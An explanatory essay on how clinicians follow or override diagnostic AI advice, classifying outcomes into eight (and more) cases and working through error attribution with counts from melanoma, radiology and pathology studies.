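# When clinicians follow or override diagnostic decision support: the possible outcomes and who or what is responsible for the errors

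## Decision support, diagnostic error and three meanings of attribution

Diagnostic decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a probability, a list of candidate diagnoses or an alert about a particular patient. The clinician can accept or reject the advice, and signs the final diagnosis either way. In 2026 the term covers warnings built into electronic health records, programs that analyze scans, and large language models, which process a written case and answer in prose. These tools and the clinicians who use them all make mistakes, so a wrong diagnosis raises the question of who or what was responsible.

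*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial in which software analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by primary care at five hospital trusts. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people. For 53 of them, the X-ray had been reported as normal although the software had classed it as abnormal. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis in this group was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the report and the software had classed the X-ray as abnormal.

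"Whose error was it?" is really three questions about this patient.

The question of origin is who or what first made the mistake. It was not necessarily the radiologist, even though the report was wrong and the software's output was right. The software could flag an X-ray for any of nine kinds of finding, including an enlarged heart, so a flag does not show that it detected the tumour. The tumour may also have been invisible on the film, in which case the mistake began with the limits of the chest X-ray as a test.

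Something counts as a cause of the final diagnosis if changing it alone would have changed the diagnosis. Had the radiologist followed the flag, the patient would probably have had a CT scan sooner. The same might be true if the software had raised fewer false alarms. The report and the software disagreed on 28,261 X-rays in the trial, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in only 24% of them. A radiologist who has seen that most such disagreements need no action has some reason to discount the next one. Woznitza and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. So the software's mistakes on other patients could help to cause an error on a patient for whom the software was right. The count of 53 does not show that this happened, or even that each radiologist looked at the flag.

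Fault concerns who fell short of a duty. Radiologists owe their patients a competent reading, not a perfect one. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* followed up malignant spinal lesions that software had flagged on earlier scans. Twelve of them were not identifiable when a radiologist looked again without the software's help, and on average 228 days passed before a radiologist first reported them. It is hard to blame a radiologist for missing those lesions unaided. A flag on the screen might create a duty to look again, and a hospital that installs software with a great many false alarms might fail in a duty of its own. The law separates fault from correctness quite sharply. According to Solaiman and Cohen's *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), American malpractice liability depends mainly on whether the physician met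 the standard of care, whatever the software recommended.

For our patient, then, the error may have originated with the radiologist, the software's false alarms may have helped cause it, and perhaps nobody was at fault.

### What the software offers

Rule-based alerts are the simplest kind of decision support. People write a condition, and the software displays a warning whenever a patient's record meets it. A sepsis alert, for instance, might fire when temperature, heart rate and white-cell count all cross set limits. If the alert is wrong, an investigator can usually find the rule that fired and check whether the rule or the data was at fault.

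Image-reading programs learn from examples instead, so they have no written rules to inspect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes one in daily use at an American health system. It looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung, and its developer trained it on more than 15,000 expert-annotated CT scans. It classifies each new scan as embolism or no embolism. A positive result moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, with a bright orange alert and a preview image on which a heat map highlights the suspicious region. A scan with a negative result keeps its place and gets a grey indicator. Regulators call software that reorders a queue in this way computer-aided triage and notification, and researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have studied how much time it saves in *Impact of AI-Triage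 on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025).

Language models work from the written case. NEJM Clinician describes a published exercise in which a master clinician and an AI system named "Dr. CaBot" each worked through the case of a 36-year-old man with sepsis, without access to the other's reasoning. The editors printed the system's discussion word for word, including its errors. General-purpose models are already used in healthcare, though very unevenly across the world (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). The same report describes their abilities as "jagged", meaning that a model may do well on a hard task and fail on a simpler one. A clinician therefore can't safely conclude from a good answer on a difficult case that the model will get easy cases right.

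Advice can also take several forms, such as a label (embolism or no embolism), a score, a ranked list of diagnoses or an alert that interrupts other work. Many programs that read images also mark the suspected abnormality, and the mark can be wrong even when the score seems right. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 breast cancers found after a negative screening mammogram. The software had given 10 of those mammograms an intermediate or elevated risk score, but it had marked the cancer in only 3 of them and a different part of the breast in the other 7. Whether the software was right in those 7 cases depends on whether it is judged by its score or its mark.

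### The order of work

A clinician and software can work in three orders. In clinician-first work, the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing any advice. In advice-first work, the software delivers its result before the clinician looks at the case, as when the embolism software moves a scan up the queue with an orange alert. In concurrent work, the case and the advice appear together, as when a mammogram opens with the software's marks already on it.

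Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, tested a clinician-first arrangement for catching missed diagnoses. A CT scan received a manual review if the radiologist's report was negative, the software's result was positive and the radiologist had not viewed that result. Of more than 111,000 scans, 46 were reviewed, and 26 of these showed a diagnosis that the radiologist had missed.

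The order matters because it affects whether we can tell how the radiologist reached the diagnosis. Suppose the software reports an embolism and the radiologist's final report does too. The radiologist may have seen the clot unaided or only after the heat map pointed to it. Clinician-first work leaves a record of the first diagnosis, meaning what the clinician concluded before seeing the advice, and that record shows which happened. The other two orders leave no such record, and the final report is the same in both cases.

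In the embolism study, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues linked the software's predictions to signed radiology reports and found that radiologists rejected 30% of positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They suggest that radiologists may have learned from experience when the flags were reliable, or may have developed automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself. A hospital would welcome the learning but worry about the bias, and the rate of agreement is consistent with both. Checking the radiologists' first diagnoses against later evidence about the patients would help greatly in distinguishing the two explanations.

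Laboratory researchers usually record people's decisions before showing them advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and in 20 of them participants decided both before and after seeing the advice. But 20 of the 22 used lay people or online crowd workers rather than people with expertise in the task, so the best records of changed decisions mostly come from non-clinicians.

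Advice-first software can change when a scan is read without influencing the reading itself. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes one study in which software moved suspicious brain scans up the queue without the radiologists' knowledge. The median time to report non-urgent scans that the software had flagged fell from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologists read each scan unaided, so they had no advice to follow or override.

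The same is true when researchers run software on old scans. *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers* (2025), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a 41-year-old woman whose screening examination a reader interpreted as negative. Ten months later she had a lump in her left breast that proved to be invasive cancer. When researchers ran the software on the original images, it marked the spot with high scores. This result is evidence of what the software can detect, but it gives little evidence of what the original reader would have done with the mark, so it would be a mistake to count her case as an override.

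### Error and harm

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an "accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to convey that explanation to the patient. The definition depends on whether the patient receives such an explanation, so an error can occur even when no one did anything wrong.

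Other definitions consider how the diagnosis was reached. The National Academies committee contrasts its own definition with one based on missed opportunities to reach the right diagnosis earlier, and with another that requires a mistake somewhere in the diagnostic process. A careful clinician can fail to diagnose a disease that presents atypically, which is an error under the committee's definition even though the process did not fail. The process can also fail without causing a diagnostic error, as when a radiologist passes a chest X-ray as clear but a primary care clinician spots the problem on the same image. The committee calls this a near miss because the patient still got the right diagnosis.

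The committee describes an older classification that sorts errors by their source. No-fault errors include those that follow from misleading information given by the patient, system-related errors include equipment failures and poor communication, and cognitive errors include faulty reasoning. The committee also warns that these sources interact, because a badly organised system can lead a clinician into a cognitive error, and this interaction is one reason to distinguish cause from fault.

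A mistake by the software need not become a diagnostic error. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, the software missed 11 bleeds inside the skull, but the final reports had correctly recorded all of them. One of the patients, an 83-year-old who had come in after a minor fall, spent four days under observation and went home without any intervention.

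Whether a patient was harmed has to be established separately from whether the diagnosis was wrong. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway, or may die for lack of treatment. A correct diagnosis can also cause harm if it leads to treatment for a disease that would never have troubled the patient. This is overdiagnosis, which the National Academies committee keeps separate from error. The 53 people in the chest X-ray trial were diagnosed late, and Woznitza and colleagues say that the delay potentially fell within a window when CT could have found the cancer at an early stage. The length of the delay doesn't show how many of the 53 lost a chance of better treatment.

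### Who decides what was right

Judging whether a diagnosis is right or wrong requires a reference standard, which is the test, follow-up or expert panel that determines the correct answer. The usual measures of accuracy compare the software's answers with that standard. *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* gives counts for 779 chest CT scans, which software and expert radiologists each checked for suspicious findings.

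| | Radiologists: positive | Radiologists: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: positive | 136 | 136 | 272 |
| Software: negative | 11 | 496 | 507 |
| Total | 147 | 632 | 779 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the software flags (136 of 147, or 92.5%). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged (496 of 632, or 78.5%). Positive predictive value, the figure a clinician looking at a flag cares about most, is the share of flags that are correct (136 of 272, or 50%).

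In those definitions, "truly" means "according to the radiologists". Their own reading was the reference standard, and only nine of the 790 people in the programme had lung cancer. A "false positive" in this table means that the software disagreed with the radiologists. Under this standard, the radiologists' reading is always correct, including when they override the software, so the table can't show how often they err.

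Other standards have limitations too. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covered 3,902 brain scans, of which two radiologists and three programs unanimously read 3,517 as negative. Only the remaining 385 went to adjudication. If all five readers had missed the same bleed, the study would have counted it as a correct negative. Long follow-up can catch such shared errors. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 39 months of follow-up and found a sensitivity of 54.1% for the software and 43.7% for the first human reader. However, some of the cancers counted as misses may not have been visible on the day of the mammogram.

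Predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, 1.6% of patients had cancer, and the software had a sensitivity of 60.9% and a specificity of 83.3%. Among 10,000 such patients, about 160 would have cancer, and the software would flag about 97 of them. It would also flag about 1,640 of the 9,840 patients without cancer. Only 5.6% of the flags would be correct, even though the specificity is higher than in the Brazilian study.

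### Advice that is not a single answer

When the advice is a yes-or-no label, clinicians follow it if they adopt it as their final diagnosis and override it if their final diagnosis differs. The first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible cases.

Clinicians can follow or override a risk score only after someone has chosen the cut-off that turns it into a recommendation. The software in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* rates risk from 1 to 10, with 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with a score of 8 as negative is overriding the software if the clinic recalls women at 8 or above, but agreeing with it if the clinic recalls only at 10. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* similarly concludes that recall rates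 appear to depend on where a clinic sets the cut-off and how it settles disagreements, not on the algorithm. If the advice is wrong because the cut-off was badly chosen, the error may have originated with whoever chose it.

Where clinician and software both state probabilities, researchers can measure movement instead of sorting cases into two boxes. Raees and Papangelis list "weight of advice" among the measures in use. In its usual form it is the change in the person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice:

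weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A clinician who starts at 20%, sees advice of 70% and ends at 45% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, halfway between ignoring it and adopting it. The formula works only when the clinician makes an estimate before seeing the advice, and it does not show whether the clinician was right to change that estimate.

Ranked lists make it harder to classify a clinician's decision as following or overriding the advice. If a language model offers five diagnoses and the clinician settles on the third, this is an override under a strict rule that counts only the top entry as advice. A loose rule that counts any entry would classify the same decision as following the advice, but it makes the software look accurate and leaves the clinician little room to disagree with it. Either rule is workable so long as researchers choose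 it before they know the outcomes.

Diagnostic software can give advice that is only partly right. *Missed Diagnosis of Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma on Noncontrast Computed Tomography* reports a kidney cancer that radiologists and clinicians had failed to recognise. Software that the authors ran afterwards flagged the lesion as suspicious, but put it in the wrong place and described contrast enhancement on a scan done without contrast. A clinician who saw that output could sensibly have acted on the suspicion but disregarded the location and the reported enhancement.

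## The eight ways a decision with advice can turn out

Suppose a patient has a mole that is either a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, which is harmless. A dermatologist records a first diagnosis, sees a system's advice, and then signs a final diagnosis. Three yes-or-no facts describe the outcome: whether the first diagnosis was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the dermatologist changed the diagnosis. Together they give eight possible cases. The table gives an example of each, and the mole is a melanoma in every row.

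| Case | First diagnosis | Advice | Final diagnosis | Where a mistake began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma | no mistake |
| Shared error | nevus | nevus | nevus | clinician and system |
| Correct acceptance | nevus | melanoma | melanoma | clinician (corrected) |
| Mistaken acceptance | melanoma | nevus | nevus | system |
| Correct override | melanoma | nevus | melanoma | system (corrected) |
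| Mistaken override | nevus | melanoma | nevus | clinician |
| Unprompted change to a wrong answer | melanoma | melanoma | nevus | clinician, on second thoughts |
| Unprompted change to a right answer | nevus | nevus | melanoma | clinician and system (corrected) |

In four of the cases, the dermatologist and the system disagree. The dermatologist then either accepts the advice by changing to the system's answer or overrides it by keeping the first diagnosis. In a correct acceptance, the dermatologist mistakes a melanoma for a nevus but changes the diagnosis after the system flags it. In a mistaken acceptance, the dermatologist recognises the melanoma but gives up that diagnosis because the system classed the mole as a nevus. In a correct override, the dermatologist recognises the melanoma and keeps that diagnosis despite the same bad advice. In a mistaken override, the dermatologist mistakes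 the melanoma for a nevus and keeps that diagnosis despite a correct warning.

In the other four cases, the system agrees with the dermatologist's first diagnosis. In correct agreement, both recognise the melanoma and a surgeon removes it. In a shared error, both mistake it for a nevus and the patient goes home with an untreated cancer. Clinicians also sometimes abandon a diagnosis that the system agreed with. This unprompted change can turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one or the reverse.

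The last column of the table assumes the clinician-first order, in which the clinician makes a judgment before seeing the system's advice. In the other two orders, an apparent shared error may have started with the system alone. Both mistakes in a shared error may also come from an earlier problem, such as a blurred photograph.

An error's origin also doesn't determine its cause. In a mistaken acceptance, the system gives a wrong diagnosis, and the dermatologist abandons a correct one to accept it. The final diagnosis would have been right if the system had been right or if the dermatologist had kept the original diagnosis.

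### Other names for the same cases

Researchers use several sets of terms for these cases. Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), distinguishes three errors that he, Åsa Melhus and David Stuckler had discussed in *Nature Communications* in 2024. A "true conflict error" is a mistaken override, a "false conflict error" is a mistaken acceptance, and a "false confirmation error" is a shared error. "True" and "false" refer to whether the system's answer was correct, and "conflict" and "confirmation" to whether it disagreed or agreed with the clinician's. Rosenbacke argues that earlier researchers had concentrated on true conflict errors, partly because they treated AI as infallible, which would rule out the other two errors.

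Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, accepted these three errors and added a fourth, the "true confirmation error", in which clinician and system are both right but the clinician then changes to a wrong answer. They also added the four cases that end in a correct diagnosis. Calculating error rates requires counting these cases too, because 40 mistaken overrides would be alarming if clinicians had 50 opportunities to make one, but much less so if they had 1,000.

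An older term for a mistaken acceptance is "negative consultation", which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) takes from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. In the 2026 experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. Negative consultations made up about 7% of the assisted estimates, a total that includes cases where the AI was right and a negative consultation was impossible. Earlier medical studies had found between 6% and 11%.

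Research on reliance often uses only four cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes this scheme, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The scheme leaves out every decision in which the person and the system agreed at first, because agreement does not show whether the person relied on the advice.

| Case | Name in the eight-case scheme of 2024 | Name in research on reliance |
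|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | true confirmation (correct) | none |
| Shared error | false confirmation error | none |
| Correct acceptance | true conflict (correct) | correct AI reliance |
| Mistaken acceptance | false conflict error | over-reliance |
| Correct override | false conflict (correct) | correct self-reliance |
| Mistaken override | true conflict error | incorrect self-reliance |
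| Unprompted change to a wrong answer | true confirmation error | none |
| Unprompted change to a right answer | false confirmation (correct) | none |

### Counting the cases in a melanoma study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with the data needed to count all eight cases. Clinicians first diagnosed images of melanomas and nevi without help. In later phases, at least two weeks apart, they diagnosed the same images with the system's answer, and with the answer plus an explanation in dermatologists' terms. Wies and colleagues, who had worked on the study, compared the unaided diagnoses with those made with explained advice, covering 1,508 decisions by 109 clinicians.

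| Case | All 109 clinicians | Best 15 | Worst 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | 795 | 145 | 99 |
| Shared error | 131 | 12 | 37 |
| Correct acceptance | 199 | 7 | 52 |
| Mistaken acceptance | 64 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct override | 82 | 14 | 18 |
| Mistaken override | 160 | 6 | 52 |
| Unprompted change to a wrong answer | 58 | 8 | 4 |
| Unprompted change to a right answer | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| **All decisions** | **1,508** | **205** | **272** |
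| Right before advice | 999 | 179 | 127 |
| Right after advice | 1,095 | 167 | 173 |

Taken together, the clinicians were right 999 times before the advice (66%) and 1,095 times after it (73%). The gain of 96 is the balance of changes in both directions:

(199 + 19) − (64 + 58) = 96

Clinicians corrected 218 wrong diagnoses but changed 122 correct ones to incorrect ones. The rise from 66% to 73% doesn't show those 122 errors.

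After the advice, 413 diagnoses were wrong. Mistaken overrides made up 39% of these, shared errors 32%, mistaken acceptances 15% and unprompted changes 14%. The clinician alone was the origin of 53% of the errors (the mistaken overrides and the unprompted changes), the system alone of 15%, and both of 32%. The four-case scheme would leave out the shared errors and the unprompted changes, which are 189 of the 413.

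The system alone was right 1,212 times, or 80%, so the clinicians did worse with its advice than the system did alone. They corrected 101 of its wrong answers but rejected 218 of its right ones.

Clinicians were only a little more willing to accept good advice than bad. When they were wrong and the system was right, they changed to its answer in 199 of 359 decisions (55%). When they were right and the system was wrong, they changed in 64 of 146 (44%). Researchers who study reliance would express this as two scores, a relative AI-reliance of 0.55 (199 of 359) and a relative self-reliance of 0.56 (82 of 146). Perfect judgement would score 1 on both, and tossing a coin at every disagreement would score about 0.5 on both. The advice still helped overall, because the system was right in most of the disagreements in this study.

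*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) presents its results in the same way for a different task, in which 20 physicians predicted whether immunotherapy would control a patient's lung cancer. Physicians adopted 74.5% of correct suggestions. Lung cancer experts followed 72.2% of incorrect suggestions and non-experts followed 63.6%, so the difference between how often physicians followed correct and incorrect advice was again small.

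The same errors can look rare or common depending on the denominator. The 64 mistaken acceptances in the melanoma study are 4% of all decisions, which is lower than the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found, but 44% of the decisions in which a mistaken acceptance was possible.

Rosenbacke concludes from the same study that new false conflict errors cancelled most of the improvement in true conflict cases. With explained advice, at least, the full counts show 64 mistaken acceptances and 199 correct ones, so the errors cancelled about a third of the improvement. The losses exceed half of the gains only if unprompted changes also count, and those are a different kind of error.

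Clinicians made 170 mistaken overrides when they saw only the system's answer and 160 when they also saw an explanation. Wies and colleagues credit the explanations with a small benefit, but clinicians sometimes diagnose the same image differently weeks later, and that could easily produce a difference of ten in 359 decisions.

An earlier melanoma study, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, found a similar mix of errors. On average, dermatologists kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice in 14 of 94 cases and shared the system's mistake in 7. In Rosenbacke's own experiment, by contrast, more than two-thirds of the errors were shared. He asked 11 physicians to assess children for recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with AI advice, then with an explanation of that advice, which produced 330 diagnoses in all.

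The design of the experiment probably explains much of the difference. Rosenbacke set the system to be right in only 60% of cases, without telling the physicians, and the more often a system is wrong, the more often it and the physician can both be wrong. It also mattered that almost all the physicians kept a wrong diagnosis once the system had agreed with it. One explained, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning."

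Safeguards that only disagreement triggers also miss shared errors. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues respond in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* to Kempt and Nagel's proposal that AI could serve as a second opinion unless its conclusion diverges significantly from the physician's. Under a rule like this, none of the 131 shared errors in the melanoma study would have gone to another doctor.

The melanoma study's percentages are not a reliable guide to what happens in a clinic. It was a reader study, in which clinicians judged images on a screen and no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Chanda and colleagues published it in January 2024, so the system is old by the standards of 2026. A more accurate system would leave fewer chances for shared errors and mistaken acceptances, so mistaken overrides could easily make up a larger share of the remaining errors. The counts also depend on which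 cases are hard for the clinicians and which are hard for the system, and in this study the two tended to err on the same cases.

### The best and worst clinicians

Wies and colleagues looked separately at the 15 clinicians who were more accurate than the system and at 20 from the bottom quarter. The first group's errors rose from 26 to 38 out of 205 decisions, while the second group's fell from 145 to 99 out of 272, so the advice seems to have hurt the first group and helped the second.

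The best group of clinicians lost more right answers than they gained, apparently because they had more to lose and not because they were more easily led astray. They changed to the system's answer in 7 of the 13 decisions where it was right and they were wrong, and in 12 of the 26 where it was wrong and they were right. Both rates are close to a half, but the second situation arose twice as often. The worst group also accepted about half of the good advice (52 of 104 decisions), but they had 104 mistakes that the system could correct and only 24 right answers that it could spoil.

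Some of the contrast may be luck, because each clinician made only about 14 diagnoses. A clinician who got 13 right without help was probably a bit lucky, and one who got 5 right was probably a bit unlucky. On a second reading, the best group would tend to do worse and the worst group better, even without advice. The best group also gave up 20 right diagnoses, and wrong advice can't explain 8 of those changes because they were unprompted.

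Rosenbacke and colleagues also wrote that AI helped to "stamp out" true conflict errors among the lowest performers. Wies and colleagues reject this because the worst group kept the wrong diagnosis in 50% of true conflicts, compared with 45% for all clinicians. I think they disagree because they use different baselines. The worst group's 52 corrections were a large improvement over having no advice, but these clinicians were no better than their colleagues at using the advice they got.

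### More than two possible diagnoses

The melanoma study allowed only two answers, so when the clinician and the system were both wrong, they had given the same answer. Most diagnostic questions have more than two possible answers, so the two can disagree and both be wrong. For example, a clinician might diagnose a patient's chest pain as a heart attack and the system might diagnose it as a pulmonary embolism, when the patient has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery.

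If the clinician keeps the diagnosis of heart attack, this is a shared error in the sense that the clinician and the system were both wrong and the diagnosis stood. "False confirmation" would be a poor name for it, since the advice disagreed with the clinician's diagnosis. The final error originated with the clinician, although the system had made a separate mistake. If the clinician changes to pulmonary embolism, one wrong diagnosis replaces another, and none of the eight cases fits. The final error then originated with the system, but the clinician did not give up a correct diagnosis.

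With at least four possible diagnoses, the eight cases grow to fifteen:

| Before the final decision | Final diagnoses the clinician could reach | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | the same one; a wrong one | 2 |
| Clinician right, system wrong | the clinician's; the system's; another wrong one | 3 |
| Clinician wrong, system right | the clinician's; the system's; another wrong one | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | the same one; the right one; another wrong one | 3 |
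| Both wrong, different answers | the clinician's; the system's; the right one; another wrong one | 4 |

The fifteen cases don't need separate names, because a researcher who records the three diagnoses, and not only whether each was right, can reconstruct any of the cases later. It is worth tracking whether the two wrong answers agreed, because when they differ, the clinician knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to order another test.

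*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes an academic head and neck specialist who examined a carcinoma with AI help. The AI classed the tissue as low-grade dysplasia, meaning mildly abnormal cells that have not become an invasive cancer. The specialist overrode the AI and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was still wrong but closer to the correct diagnosis. A grid that marks answers only as right or wrong cannot show this difference.

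The same study shows why the first diagnosis matters. In 19 assisted reviews, both the pathologist and the AI missed a carcinoma. In five of these, the pathologist had recognised the carcinoma when working without the AI. If the unassisted readings came first, those five were mistaken acceptances, which originated with the AI alone, rather than shared errors.

The four-case scheme also has a problem when there are more than two possible diagnoses. Participants in the experiment by von Felten and colleagues chose among a cold, influenza and dengue fever. The scheme defines correct AI reliance as a wrong first decision, correct advice and a change of decision. Someone who starts with influenza, receives the correct advice of dengue and changes to a cold would meet that definition despite ignoring the advice and ending up wrong. Acceptance therefore has to mean changing to the system's answer.

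### Lists, partial changes and wrong reasons

When the system gives a ranked list, the same decision can fall into different cases depending on how the list is scored. Suppose the system lists five diagnoses for the patient with chest pain, with pulmonary embolism first and the correct diagnosis, aortic dissection, fourth, and the clinician stays with a heart attack. Under the strict rule only the top entry counts, so the system was wrong and this is a shared error. Under the loose rule any entry counts, so the system was right and this is a mistaken override. The final error originated with the clinician either way, but the strict rule also counts a separate error by the system, so a clinician under investigation would presumably prefer that rule and a vendor would prefer the loose one.

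The strict rule suits software that hospitals use to get an answer, and the loose rule suits software meant to remind clinicians of possibilities. Researchers who record where the true diagnosis appears on the list can count results under both rules.

The randomised trial in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* used the loose rule, dividing its cases by whether the list contained the right diagnosis. Overall, physicians with the list were right in 57.4% of cases and those without it in 56.3%. When the list contained the right diagnosis, the figures were 84.1% with the list and 72.7% without it. When it didn't, they were 30.7% and 38.6%. The difference wasn't statistically significant in either subset, so the trial doesn't establish that the list helped when it contained the right diagnosis or harmed when it didn't.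 But the figures illustrate how correct and mistaken acceptances could cancel out, leaving an overall difference near zero. Because the trial compared groups, its accuracy figures can't show which individual diagnoses the list changed.

Clinicians can also accept advice in part. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of genetic test requires. Suppose the true figure and a pathologist's first estimate are both 20%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. A pathologist who moves to 28% has given the advice a weight of 0.4, and this counts as a mistaken acceptance because the final estimate is above 25%. Moving to 24% gives the advice a weight of 0.2 and counts as a correct override, although the bad advice influenced that estimate too. The error at 28% comes from the AI's estimate, even though the final figure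 is closer to the pathologist's own.

In the actual experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final figure nearly as much as the pathologist's first estimate did. Partial acceptance was therefore a normal way to use the advice, and counting cases on either side of 25% would miss much of it. For numerical estimates, it makes sense to report the weight of advice alongside the grid.

Finally, an answer can be right for a wrong reason. Image-reading systems can learn to associate melanoma with things that merely tend to appear in photographs of melanomas. Chanda and colleagues give rulers and surgical skin marks as examples. Suppose a system classes a mole as a melanoma because of a pen mark next to it, and the mole happens to be one. A dermatologist who changes a wrong diagnosis on this advice has made a correct acceptance. The final diagnosis is correct, so there is no error to explain,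 but the system's fault may cause one when another patient has a pen mark beside a nevus.

A heat map may not reveal the fault. Chanda and colleagues point out that a highlighted region shows where the system found something relevant, but not what it found. A dermatologist who sees a suspicious feature there will naturally assume that the system used the same feature. The fault was easier to detect in the mammography software described earlier, which gave some cancers a raised score but marked the wrong part of the breast.

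A bad explanation can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis, even when the system agrees with it. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations may have caused some of the 58 changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. For example, a dermatologist might correctly suspect a melanoma and see that the system agrees, but then lose confidence because the explanation points to a feature that plainly isn't there. If that happened, the change wasn't really unprompted, because the explanation prompted it, and the error originated at least partly with the system.

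## What agreement and disagreement show about who is right

Sorting a decision into one of the eight cases requires knowing the right diagnosis, which a clinician looking at the system's advice doesn't yet know. If the system contradicts a dermatologist's diagnosis, overriding it could be correct or mistaken. The dermatologist has learned only that the two disagree, but that is still informative. For a diagnosis with two possible answers, how informative it is can be calculated with one line of algebra.

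### The odds in a disagreement

Let s be the share of cases that the system gets right, c the share that the clinician gets right before seeing the advice, and b the share that both get right. The system alone is then right in s − b of cases and the clinician alone in c − b. If melanoma and nevus are the only options, the two disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so disagreements make up s + c − 2b of all cases. The chance that the system is right, given a disagreement, is

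(s − b) / (s + c − 2b)

In the melanoma study, the system was right in 1,212 of 1,508 decisions, the clinicians were right in 999, and both were right in 853. The system was therefore right in 359 of the 505 disagreements, or 71%. A clinician who knew nothing else about a case would have been right most often by accepting the system's answer in every disagreement, which is the same as letting the system decide every case.

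Writing d for the share of cases in which the two disagree, the formula becomes

1/2 + (s − c) / 2d

Whichever is more accurate overall, the clinician or the system, is right in more than half of their disagreements, and that share is larger when they disagree less often. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a clinician in 85%. If they disagree in 25% of cases, the system is right in 60% of the disagreements. If they disagree in only 10%, it is right in 75%. A vendor's accuracy figure and a clinician's track record therefore aren't enough to show how likely each is to be right in a disagreement, and someone also has to compare their answers on the same patients.

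The 71% is also an average over 109 clinicians whose accuracy varied widely. Among the 15 who were more accurate than the system, the system was right in 13 of 39 disagreements (33%). Among the 20 from the bottom quarter, it was right in 104 of 128 (81%). Deferring to the system in every disagreement would have made the first group less accurate and the second group more accurate, but clinicians rarely know for certain which group they belong to.

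### When the software is the weaker reader

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, found nearly the reverse of the melanoma result. They tested a commercial fracture-detection program on 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease). Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging read the images unaided, then again eight weeks later with the software's marks. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven disagreed with the software on the first reading, and the radiologists were right in 76 of these (88%).

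Part of the explanation is that the software was less accurate than the radiologists, classifying 74.8% of examinations correctly against their average of 83.4%. Its developer had trained it on more than 600,000 X-rays, but not specifically on X-rays of children with fragile bones, which look unusual after repeated breaks and repairs. In an earlier study of 478 other children, the software correctly cleared 84.6% of those without a fracture. In this study, it cleared only 57% of the examinations without one.

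The other part is that Pauling and colleagues compared the software with a majority of at least five of seven specialists, which is much less likely to be wrong than one radiologist. When all seven opposed the software, they were right 26 times out of 26. When five or six did, they were right 50 times out of 60. A lone radiologist in the same study should still have been right in more than half of the disagreements, since the average radiologist was more accurate than the software, but less often than the majority's 88%. The reference standard may also have favoured the radiologists, because it was the consensus of two other paediatric radiologists, who might have shared some of the readers' habits.

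Even so, readers who were more accurate than the software improved with its help. Their average accuracy rose to 90.7%, mainly because they reported fewer fractures that weren't there. When radiologists changed their classification of an image to match the software's, the change was correct 83% of the time. They apparently changed their answers where they had been unsure and kept them where the software had plainly missed a fracture. No group read the images twice without the software, so practice may account for some of the gain. Still, disagreements can be worth a second look even when the system is wrong in most of them.

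### How accurate current systems are

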